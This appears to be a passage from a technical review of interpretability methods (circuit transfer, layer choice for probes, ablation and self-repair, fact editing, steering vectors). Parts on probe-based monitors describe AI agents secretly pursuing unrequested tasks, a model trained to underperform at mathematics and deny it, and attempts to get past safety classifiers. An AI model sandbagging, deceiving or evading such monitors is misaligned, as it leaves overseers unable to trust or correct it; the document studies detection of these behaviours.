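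The model did the same thing on both sets of prompts, although comparing the two circuits makes copying appear to have moved by three layers. Testing each circuit on the other set of prompts would reveal the mistake, because both circuits would work on both sets. If the model had really used only layer 6 for one set and only layer 9 for the other, and neither head could replace the other, each circuit would fail on the other set.

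Repeating the search on new prompts of the same kind shows how much the circuit varies when the task stays the same. Better scoring can reduce this variation. The usual gradient-based method, EAP-IG, changes the input in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies it by the total change in a component's activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step, then add the results. Suppose an activation rises by 3 while the gradient is 2, then by 1 while the gradient is 0. The average gradient is 1 and the total change is 4, so EAP-IG gives a score of 4. The new method gives 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6, which is how much the output actually changed. In their tests, circuits from different samples of prompts were at least as similar with the new method as with EAP-IG, and often more so.

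A circuit that lacks an essential part can also appear to transfer if the test is too lenient. When testing a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any node in it, including edges that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the edges shared by all conditions in Pythia-1.4B from about 0.12 to 0.97.

Scores for single prompts can err in the other direction, because dividing by a very small effect exaggerates the circuit's error. If the full model's effect on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the circuit is off by only 0.20, but its effect is 21 times the model's. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor scores usually came from prompts like this.

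By these standards, the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are still fairly good evidence of different mechanisms. The main gap is that Rai and colleagues estimated their margin of noise by resampling the test prompts, which leaves out the variation from repeating the search. The near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found is too consistent to be random noise, since prompts in the same group of templates gave similar circuits. But overlap could also be low if two routes were available for both templates and the search consistently found a different one for each. Wu and colleagues also describe patching a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, which instead made singular verbs more likely, but a single case doesn't show how often circuits fail to transfer.

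There is also no level of overlap below which circuits stop being interchangeable. In the copying task, circuits with an overlap of 0.37 worked on each other's prompts. The circuits for the first and eighth boxes had a higher overlap of 0.41, but one failed badly on the other's questions. These figures come from different models and search methods, but Rai and colleagues' own results also suggest that there is no such threshold. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs where both circuits transferred and 0.55 for pairs where only one did.

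The two sets of transfer results are also compatible. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the structure of the copying task unchanged, but asking about the eighth box instead of the first, or adding a third person to a sentence, can change what the model has to keep track of. Models may well use one mechanism for both common and rare words, but several across changes of the second kind.

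### The depth of the components that differ

A circuit can change without any operation changing layer. In the models trained on two rules, copying relied on attention heads and the memorised table relied on MLPs, but the heads and MLPs were in the same three layers. Results from these models show that the transfer test can detect a switch between kinds of components, but not whether it can detect one operation that runs at two depths.

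The measures used to compare circuits don't record depth either. Edges from two different heads count as equally different whether both heads are in layer 6 or one is in layer 6 and the other in layer 20. The low overlaps between templates and the failed transfers between task variants could therefore mean that the computation moved to other layers, or that it used different components in the same layers.

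In the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the share of edges common to all conditions didn't consistently rise or fall with depth, so the differences between circuits weren't concentrated in early or late layers. This doesn't show whether an edge missing from one circuit has a counterpart at another depth that does the same job.

The heads that do the copying provide more useful evidence. In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers identified 25 heads that attend from the last token to the word the model should copy. All 25 were among the circuit components shared across conditions, so the same heads were available for copying rare and common words. Each layer of this model has only 16 heads, so the 25 must occupy at least two layers. This supports the idea that training can produce several copies of a small, general operation, even if it rarely does so for individual facts.

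The head that contributes most could still vary from prompt to prompt. The searches pooled at least 64 prompts for each circuit, and a successful transfer shows only that a circuit can perform the task when the rest of the model can't contribute. The full model might rely on a different head for the same prompt. Settling this would require measuring how much each copying head contributes on single prompts, then checking whether the heads that contribute most are in different layers for different prompts.

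The layer at which the prediction could be read out, at least, varied with word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the prediction settled about seven layers later for the rarest words than for the most common ones when measured with the logit lens, and about five layers later with a tuned lens. Common words may have an advantage as default guesses. Despite the delay, the circuit for common words worked on prompts for rare words, and vice versa.

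## What a probe at one layer misses

If a property becomes readable at different layers for different inputs, a probe at one layer can miss it in some of them. How many inputs the probe misses depends on how researchers choose the layer and whether the property stays readable in later layers.

### How researchers choose the layer

The usual method is to train a separate probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a group of labelled examples that the probes haven't seen. Let correct_l(x) be 1 if the probe at layer l classifies input x correctly, and 0 otherwise. The chosen layer is the one with the highest average over n validation examples:

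accuracy_l = (1/n) · Σ correct_l(x_i)

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) applied this method to 16 open models in *Legible Failures*. Each prompt contains eight nouns paired with eight action words, 64 random tokens and a question about which action belongs to one of the nouns. In each run, they trained the probes on 200 prompts, chose the layer on another 200 and measured accuracy on a further 200.

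The last group is necessary because the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is. Suppose that probes at 32 layers are each right 70 per cent of the time in the long run. On 200 examples, chance alone moves each result by about 3 points, and the best of 32 independent results would be about 77 per cent on average. (Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so the real inflation is smaller.)

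In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model starts its answer, whether it will solve a problem. They searched over the layer together with the token position and the penalty on large weights, using five-fold cross-validation.

All these methods compare averages, which can hide differences between inputs, as they can in ablation. For example, two models could have the same detection rates, with a probe at layer 12 detecting some property in 60 per cent of the inputs that have it and a probe at layer 18 detecting it in 30 per cent, but differ in which inputs each probe detects it in.

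| Where the property is readable | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only at layer 12 | 60% | 30% |
| Only at layer 18 | 30% | 0% |
| At both layers | 0% | 30% |
| At neither layer | 10% | 40% |
| Found at layer 12 alone | 60% | 60% |
| Found by reading both layers | 90% | 60% |

Choosing the probe's layer by validation accuracy gives layer 12 in both models. In model A, a probe at layer 12 fails on 30 per cent of the inputs, even though the answer can be read from another layer. In model B, probing a second layer adds nothing. The two models have the same accuracy curve over layers, so the curve doesn't show whether probing a second layer would help.

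The chosen layer can also change with the random seed, as it did for 10 of the 16 models when Ravulapalli and colleagues ran their experiment with three seeds. Across all the models, the chosen layer was between 49 and 92 per cent of the way through the network. The researchers regard such changes as normal when the selection is repeated on a few hundred examples.

Which layer is selected for a probe doesn't matter if the property is equally readable at several layers on the same inputs. It matters more if the layers work on different inputs. For example, if the property is readable only at layer 12 on 46 per cent of inputs and only at layer 18 on another 44 per cent, either choice misses more than half of the inputs. The selection will also often change between validation samples, because with 200 examples the 2-point gap between the layers has a sampling error of about 7 points.

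In the binding results, the chosen probe predicted the right action on 29 per cent of the prompts that the model itself got wrong, in the median model, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight actions. These results don't show whether the right action was readable at another layer on any of the remaining prompts.

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains probes to grade text, starting with the best layer and adding the next-best only if it improves the result. In model A, this method would add layer 18 to layer 12 if layer 18 were among the limited number of top-ranked layers it considers. But if probes at layers 10 to 14 all work on nearly the same 60 per cent of inputs, those layers may fill the list, and layer 18 would not be tested.

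### More layers, more false alarms

Reading more layers also gives every harmless input more chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose a system has 32 probes, one per layer, and raises an alarm if any of them does. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and their errors are independent, the rate for the whole system is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^32 = 0.275

or 27.5 per cent. To bring this back to 1 per cent, each probe could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless input in 3,200. That requires much stricter thresholds, which make each probe miss more of the inputs it should catch. Real probes share many of their errors because the residual stream changes gradually. If all 32 raised false alarms on exactly the same inputs, the total would stay at 1 per cent, so the true cost usually lies somewhere between these figures.

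A system can avoid separate alarms by combining the layers into one score with one threshold. A plain average is safe but can drown out a brief signal. If the property gives a score of 4 at one layer and 0 at the other 31, the average is only 0.125. A joint linear probe instead learns a weight vector w_l for each layer:

score = w_1 · h_1 + w_2 · h_2 + ... + w_L · h_L + b

A probe that reads several layers can learn weights near zero for the layers that don't help. The weights are the same for every input, but the probe adds up the layers' contributions, so a strong signal at either layer 12 or layer 18 can raise the score above the threshold. A probe with attention over layers can instead calculate new weights for each input.

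Probing every layer takes little extra computation because the model has already computed each layer's state. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on 46 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each state, takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

### Whether later layers keep what earlier ones add

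The main defence of probing at a fixed layer is that the residual stream carries information forward. If so, a probe at layer 18 in model A would detect the property on every input where it appears by that layer, which is 90 per cent of them. Researchers would choose layer 18 by validation and would not need to probe both layers.

Probes can still read some properties near the final layer. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports early experiments on detecting requests for help with biological weapons, in which linear probes performed consistently well up to the model's final layer. Retraining only that layer as a classifier worked about as well as using a separate model that needed a quarter as much compute as the full one. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. Most of the information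 needed to recognise these requests must therefore have been present just before the final layer.

Other properties fade. Okamoto and Sarti created 28 dialogues in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played two people planning a research project. Each speaker was a school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor. The instructions gave only the speaker's own level, so the model had to infer the partner's level from the partner's messages. Okamoto and Sarti trained probes on the model's state just before each new turn, at every fourth of its 80 layers.

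Probe accuracy for the partner's level peaked at 79 per cent at layer 8 and fell almost to chance (25 per cent) by layer 40. Accuracy for the speaker's own level stayed above 60 per cent at every layer. A probe at layer 40 might therefore work well for the speaker's level but fail for the partner's, even though the model represented the partner's level clearly at layer 8.

The fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model erased the partner's level. The probes had only 56 speakers from which to learn about states of 8,192 numbers each. With so few examples, even an unchanged vector is harder to find once the stream has grown. Okamoto and Sarti also took the difference between states from two dialogues and added it at layer 8. Only about 1 per cent of the expected change reached a probe at the last layer. That is consistent with fading, but probes could barely detect the partner's level at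 that layer anyway. The fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that a late probe can miss an early property, but weaker evidence that the information is gone.

Readability can also fall and then recover. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B, both with 80 layers, probe accuracy for the relation between two words peaks around layers 12 to 16, dips, and peaks again around layers 25 to 33. The two peaks might mean that different word pairs are readable at different depths, as in model A, or that the same pairs are readable twice. The peaks are clearest in the separate outputs of the attention and MLP parts, not in the residual stream. These outputs can lack information that the stream still carries, so the dip is weak evidence against the defence.

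When about 100 words of filler follow the word pair and the probe is applied at the last filler word, the relation becomes readable at later layers than it does without the filler, because attention must first carry the information to that position. A layer chosen on short texts may therefore be too early for longer ones, even if the model computes the relation at the same layer in both.

### Single-layer and multi-layer probes compared

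The clearest evidence for reading many layers comes from a safety classifier for Anthropic's Claude models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a joint linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the model's safeguards, at a threshold that would block 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Probes that used fewer layers consistently missed more attacks.

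The company then ran a similar probe on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, as the first stage of a two-stage system. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. A first stage can tolerate many more false alarms than a final decision, so it is well suited to a probe that reads many layers.

Probing many layers can work better than probing one even if the property is found at the same layers for every input. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two layers both carry a property on every input, with independent noise, and a probe at either layer has an AUROC of 0.92. Averaging the two probes' scores raises the AUROC to about 0.98.

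How a probe combines the layers also matters. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares several ways to detect harmful prompts from a model's internal states. Each probe combines the tokens within each layer, then combines the layers in the same way. The baseline uses only the model's output scores for the first token of its reply. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.2-3B, which balance the share of harmful prompts detected against the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful.

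| Method | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Output scores only | 77.8 | 83.8 |
| All layers, fixed pooling | 73.5 | 82.8 |
| All layers, simple learned weights | 80.5 | 86.0 |
| All layers, self-attention | 84.5 | 88.6 |

Fixed pooling over all the layers did worse than the baseline on both sets, so reading more layers isn't enough. The simple learned weights did better with about 100,000 trainable parameters, fewer than the baseline's 130,000, so that improvement doesn't come from a larger probe. The self-attention version is much larger, with 35 million. The results don't show how much of the gain comes from reading more layers, because the better methods also learn which tokens to read, and the baseline is a different kind of readout from a probe at the best intermediate layer.

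The same problem affects the largest test on dishonest statements. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model says something it should know to be false. All their systems used six layers between 30 and 90 per cent of the way through the model. For the simpler systems, they trained one probe per layer on a single token and averaged the scores of the probes that had learned the task well enough. The joint probes took all six layers together as input, across the last user message and the reply.

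On held-out examples for Qwen3.5-397B, single-layer probes had a mean AUROC of 0.925 if they were linear and 0.956 if they were small neural networks. The joint probes reached 0.997 and 0.998. The single-layer scores are averages over the six layers, so this comparison probably overstates the joint probes' advantage over a probe at a well-chosen layer.

The joint probes' advantage was smaller when the researchers used the probes in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces, to catch AI agents secretly working on a task the user hadn't asked for. After each action, they asked the agent whether it had done anything beyond the request, filled in both "Yes" and "No" as the reply, and compared the probe's scores for the two replies. On most of the larger models, the joint probes and the averaged single-layer probes were within 0.05 of each other.

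Kimi K3 was the exception, with scores of 0.89 for averaged linear probes, 0.94 for averaged small neural networks and 0.98 for the joint probes. On BashArena, another set of agent tasks, the joint probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 for this model and the averages scored 0.73 to 0.85. The averages already use all six layers, so access to more layers can't by itself explain the gap. It may come from the extra tokens, combinations of layers that an average can't express, or both. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, however, the averaged linear probes caught more of the hidden work in SHADE-Arena than any other detector when each could flag at most 1 per cent of honest steps.

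A probe that reads several layers together can also do slightly worse than one that reads a single layer. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) used linear probes to detect whether an agent had been exposed to instructions planted by an attacker. Single-layer probes at layers 4, 12, 18 and 24 had an average AUROC of 0.964, while probes that combined three adjacent layers averaged 0.956. The combined probes may have scored lower because they had three times as many weights but the same training schedule. Combining adjacent layers also couldn't help much if the property moved from layer 4 on one input to layer 18 on another. But the high scores at four widely separated layers suggest that the property didn't move much and is readable through most of the model once it appears.

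*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also shows that one layer can be enough for a useful monitor. It used a single layer from the middle of the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to detect the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the findings informed the probes Google has deployed. The main difficulty was prompts that differed from the training data, rather than the choice of layer.

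### Failures with other causes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost over ten times as much for similar results. Existing probe designs trained this way did badly on long prompts. If 20 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01. A probe that used the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average kept this signal and was more accurate on long prompts while reading the same layer.

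Cunningham, Peng and colleagues provide an even cleaner comparison. A probe that averaged over all the tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. Keeping the trained weights but scoring each token, smoothing the scores and taking the maximum put it between their second- and third-smallest classifiers. The layer can't explain the improvement, because it didn't change. (Taking a maximum over tokens adds chances for false alarms, just as reading more layers does.)

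A probe can also be at the right layer but read the wrong direction. The tuned lens showed that the form of the states changes with depth, so a probe trained at layer 12 may fail at layer 18 even if the property is still there. A model may also use different directions for different inputs at the same layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite evidence that models represent different kinds of deception differently, so a linear probe trained on one kind could miss another, whichever layer it reads.

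Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.78 when the model was set to reason briefly, but 0.64 at the highest reasoning setting, where a small neural network reached 0.76. They conclude that the information is still present but harder for a linear probe to extract. Training each probe included a search over layers, so an outdated choice of layer is unlikely to explain the drop. But at the middle setting the neural network scored 0.67 and the linear probe 0.70, so the neural network isn't consistently better. Longer reasoning also makes the outcome depend more on steps the model takes after the probe reads its state, and no layer can contain the results of those steps yet.

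Sometimes the information appears only when the prompt changes. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a model trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics and deny it. Their probe barely distinguished its false denials from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.63. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They argue that without the example, the model may not have represented the denial as false. If so, probing more layers wouldn't have helped.

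Labels can affect the result more than the choice of layer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into a model's written reasoning and recorded whether it ignored, corrected or followed each one. Probes on states from all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B predicted the outcome with 99.9 per cent accuracy when the labels came from a keyword rule, but accuracy fell to 75.0 per cent on the same states when the labels came from a language model that read each continuation. The keyword rule had tended to give different labels to different kinds of inserted error, so probes using its labels could succeed by recognising the kind of error.

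Researchers could test directly whether the location varies between inputs by recording which inputs each layer's probe gets right, with every probe set to the same false-alarm rate. They would also need to compare two probes trained on different samples at the same layer, to measure how often probes disagree by chance. If probes at layers 12 and 18 disagree much more than two probes at layer 12 do, and a joint probe recovers the inputs that each one misses, probing at a fixed layer is a likely cause of the failures. Repeating the test with non-linear probes would help rule out the possibility that layer 12 has the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

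## What removing or patching one layer shows

Ablation can miss an operation for much the same reason a probe can. If removing a layer barely changes the output, the model may perform the operation at another layer on many of the inputs. Or the removed layer may normally perform it, and later layers compensate when that layer is missing.

Suppose that an operation adds 10 logits to the right answer, and that it runs at layer 10 on 60 per cent of inputs and at layer 14 on the rest. If nothing compensates, removing layer 10 costs 10 logits on 60 per cent of inputs and nothing on the others, so the average loss is 6. If later layers restore 70 per cent of what is missing, the average loss falls to 1.8. In general,

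average loss = p · w · (1 − r)

where p is the share of inputs on which the operation runs at that layer, w is what the operation is worth, and r is the fraction that later layers restore.

Many combinations give the same average. The loss would also be 1.8 if the operation ran at layer 10 on only 18 per cent of inputs with no compensation, or if it ran there on every input and compensation restored 82 per cent of what was lost.

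### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this kind of compensation in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention layer, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's top token. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers recompute.

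For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits.

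If layer 20 does layer 18's work after layer 18 is ablated, both layers have weights for similar work, as we would expect if an operation can happen at several depths. But this doesn't show that the location depends on the input. The intact model might use layer 18 for this work on every prompt, and layer 20 might do it only when layer 18 is ablated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text. In Pythia-1B and other models, later components often compensated for the missing head. The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, and was sometimes larger than the loss.

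Part of the compensation came from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this rescaling restored 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. It does not require any other layer to compensate for the missing head.

Rushing and Nanda also propose that heads at several depths can do the same task, and that the earliest capable head does it and leaves a signal that the task is done. Removing that head would also remove the signal, so a later head would do the task instead. Their main example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the name task with Anna, Tom and the keys. "Name mover" heads copy the right name, and "backup" heads, mostly in later layers, copy it when the name movers are removed.

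On more varied text, the backup heads sometimes copy names in the undamaged model. They also start copying when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This is the best evidence linking compensation to computation whose location varies with the input, although Rushing and Nanda don't report how often this copying happens. They also saw little sign of compensation for some basic operations, such as attending to the previous token.

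### Opposition that was already there

A later layer can also seem to compensate for the removal of an earlier one because it was already counteracting the earlier layer's effect. The table shows what each explanation implies if removing layer 10 lowers the logit by 3.

| Explanation | Layer 10 adds, undamaged model | Layer 14 adds, undamaged model | Layer 14 adds, layer 10 removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
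| Layer 14 takes over | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Layer 14 stops opposing | 10 | −7 | 0 | 3 |

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair comes from a fixed response present before any ablation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right verdict.

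Ahmad and colleagues then varied the core's signal in steps. If a core neuron's activation is a(x) on one statement and a(x') on its partner, let m be the average of the two and Δ = a(x') − a(x). They set the activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ

At a dose λ of 1, the neuron has its normal value, and at −1 it has the partner's value. At 0, it has the midpoint of those values, which doesn't distinguish the two statements.

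An ordinary ablation also corresponds to a dose, but the dose varies between inputs. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a statement and 1 on its partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, well past the partner's value. If the two activations are 3 and 2, the dose is −5. A layer can therefore seem to matter more on some inputs only because the same ablation disturbs them more.

At each dose, the researchers measured how much each of 81 later directions (mostly single neurons) contributed to the right verdict. They modelled the contribution as a straight line:

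E(λ) = own + γ · λ

With own = 1 and γ = −3, a neuron lowers the preference for the right verdict by 2 in the normal model, but raises it by 1 at the midpoint and by 4 at the partner's value. To someone who compared only the first two effects, the neuron would appear to compensate for the intervention.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of them, meaning that they contributed more as the core's signal fell. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of at most 9 per cent of each direction's range. If a component had switched on only after a certain amount of damage, its contribution would have stayed flat and then risen, instead of following a straight line.

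This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but the later neurons can still compensate in practice. One neuron in Gemma went from lowering the preference by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the researchers weakened and reversed the core's signal. The results come mainly from one task, although seven of the ten heads the researchers could test in GPT-2 Small's name task followed the same kind of line. The researchers also chose the directions for their connection to words about truth and falsity.

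If a later layer takes over when one is ablated, the model can do the operation at two depths. If the later layer only stops opposing the ablated layer, just one layer may do the operation, and the ablation understates that layer's contribution because it measures the net effect of both layers.

### Removing layers together

Reporting the loss for each input helps to separate these cases. In the opening example with 70 per cent restored, the losses would form two groups, with 60 per cent of inputs losing 3 logits and the rest losing none. But later layers might have compensated completely on an input with no loss, so researchers also need to remove the candidate layers together. The next table gives average losses for an operation that adds 10 logits before any opposition. A negative loss means the model improves.

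| What the model does | Remove layer 10 | Remove layer 14 | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses layer 10 on 60% of inputs and layer 14 on 40% | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Always uses layer 10; layer 14 takes over 70% if needed | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Always uses layer 10; layer 14 cancels 70% | 3 | −7 | 3 |
| Always needs both layers, one after the other | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The losses from removing each layer separately add up to the loss from removing them together only in the first case. The average losses would be the same if the layers split the computation six to four on every input, so identifying the first case also requires measuring the losses on individual inputs.

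Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) found the pattern in the second row in GPT-2 Small's name task. Removing the three main name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

The researchers also removed the name movers while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs, so that the backups couldn't respond. This led to a further loss of 0.57 logits. The backups' direct contribution was already 0.57 in the undamaged model, and it rose to 1.68 when the name movers were removed and the backups were free to respond. Their response grew gradually as more name movers were removed, which also fits the dose account.

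A joint loss can also be smaller than the sum of the separate losses, as in the last row. *Accordion* (2026) describes a language model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of three adjacent layers together caused a joint loss equal to 15 to 33 per cent of that sum. For three layers spaced four apart, the figure was 96 to 103 per cent. This may be because neighbouring layers depend on one another's outputs, but the losses alone don't establish that.

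Some behaviours may have no backup of this kind. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models used to distinguish living from non-living things, then searched for other circuits that did the same. The new circuits recovered almost none of the behaviour, although the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

### Patching in both directions

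Activation patching can reveal a backup component without removing it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare components to logic gates. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, disrupting one in a normal run changes nothing, but restoring one in a disrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, disrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one doesn't help.

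Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how the two measurements are related:

effect of disrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

The interaction is the part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model. For one name mover head in GPT-2 Small, restoring its normal output in a run with different names raised the preference for the right name by 2.58 logits. Putting its disrupted output into a normal run lowered the preference by only 0.29. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, −2.28. Of the model's 144 heads, this one ranks first by the effect of restoring its output but twelfth by the effect of disrupting it.

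The same comparison could help on single inputs. If removing layer 10's output has little effect but restoring it in a disrupted run has a large effect, the layer probably contributed and something else compensated when it was removed. If neither has much effect, the operation more likely ran elsewhere. Researchers would need to patch only what layer 10 adds to the residual stream, not the full stream after it.

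A small effect from restoring a head does not show that the head is unimportant. The heads that detect the repeated name in GPT-2 had almost no effect when Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored them one at a time, because their contribution depends on other heads being active. The label "backup" can also mislead, because three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. These three seem to work alongside the name movers rather than replace them.

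### Tracing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the restoring direction to find where a model recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, requires three runs:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the internal states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model becomes less likely to answer "Seattle".
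3. Repeat the noisy run, restore one saved state, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, the most for any layer at that token. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

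To test this account, they changed facts by editing one MLP layer. They treated its output matrix W as a table that returns a value vector v for a key vector k. The key represents the subject, and the researchers chose a value that made the model give a new answer, such as Paris for the Space Needle. They then made a small change to W so that

W_new · k = v

The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored where the edits were made. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked whether this held for individual facts by tracing 652 of them in GPT-J, a 28-layer model usually edited at layer 6. For many facts, the strongest effects were at other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

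Editing did not work best at the layer where tracing located a fact, although it should have if the fact were stored there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked. The strength of the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and the two together explained 94.8 per cent.

Average editing success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Even then, tracing explained at most 3.2 per cent more of the variation in success than the choice of layer did.

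An edit at one layer may override information that other layers supply, so a successful edit shows that the layer can control the answer, not that it held the original fact. Tracing also points to different layers for different facts, but this doesn't show that the same lookup moves between layers. Each fact could have its own fixed location, and tracing identifies the layers that affect the answer, not the ones that perform the lookup.

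### Choosing an editing layer for each fact

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) measured how much an editing method could gain by using a different layer for each fact. The researchers tried editing each fact at every layer, then compared the best layer for each fact, chosen in hindsight, with the best single layer for the whole dataset. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer on three of their datasets.

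| Model | Choice of layer | ZSRE | WikiBio | WikiRecent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Best for each fact | 100.0% | 89.0% | 99.7% |
| | Best single layer | 99.9% | 82.6% | 98.9% |
| Llama2-7B | Best for each fact | 96.9% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| | Best single layer | 96.7% | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | Best for each fact | 100.0% | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| | Best single layer | 97.6% | 85.4% | 97.9% |

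Choosing a layer for each fact gained 6 to 8 points on WikiBio in GPT-2 XL and Gemma, but at most slightly more than 2 points in the other cases. Causal tracing was a poorer guide to which layer to edit. On WikiBio in those two models, editing the layer it selected worked only 68 to 69 per cent of the time.

Other editing methods choose layers for each fact. *HiEdit* (2026) trained a system to choose them in Llama-3-8B, and it did better than random selection. In a sample of 32 facts, the system tended to choose layers 20 and 24 for music and layers 14 and 15 for diseases. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) edits the layer that responds most strongly to the fact, along with its two neighbours.

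Choosing which layers to edit for each input can work only slightly better than always editing the same layers, or even worse. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches in Gemma3, a model that also processes images. Always editing the last three layers had a success rate of 94.8 per cent, and choosing layers for each input raised it to 96.0 per cent. But the score for generalising an edit to related inputs fell from 93.1 to 91.1.

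## Why steering at one layer works on some inputs and not on others

Choosing a separate layer for each fact improves editing only a little, but choosing one for each input reportedly improves steering more. A steering vector that makes a model sound more conscientious on one question may do nothing on the next, or have the opposite effect. If the behaviour arises at different layers for different questions, a vector added at a fixed layer will fail to change it on some of them. But the vector could also point the wrong way for some questions, or later layers could cancel its effect.

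### Building a vector and scoring its effect

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested a common way of building steering vectors, called contrastive activation addition:

1. Collect multiple-choice questions in which one answer matches the behaviour and the other doesn't. For conscientiousness, a question might ask whether the model would say that it is important to be tidy, with the options "Yes" and "No".
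2. Run each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and save the state at the answer token after layer l.
3. Average the differences between the two states to get the vector v_l.
4. On a new question, add λ · v_l at the last token.

They varied at random which letter or word stood for the matching answer, so that the vector would not simply represent "A" or "Yes".

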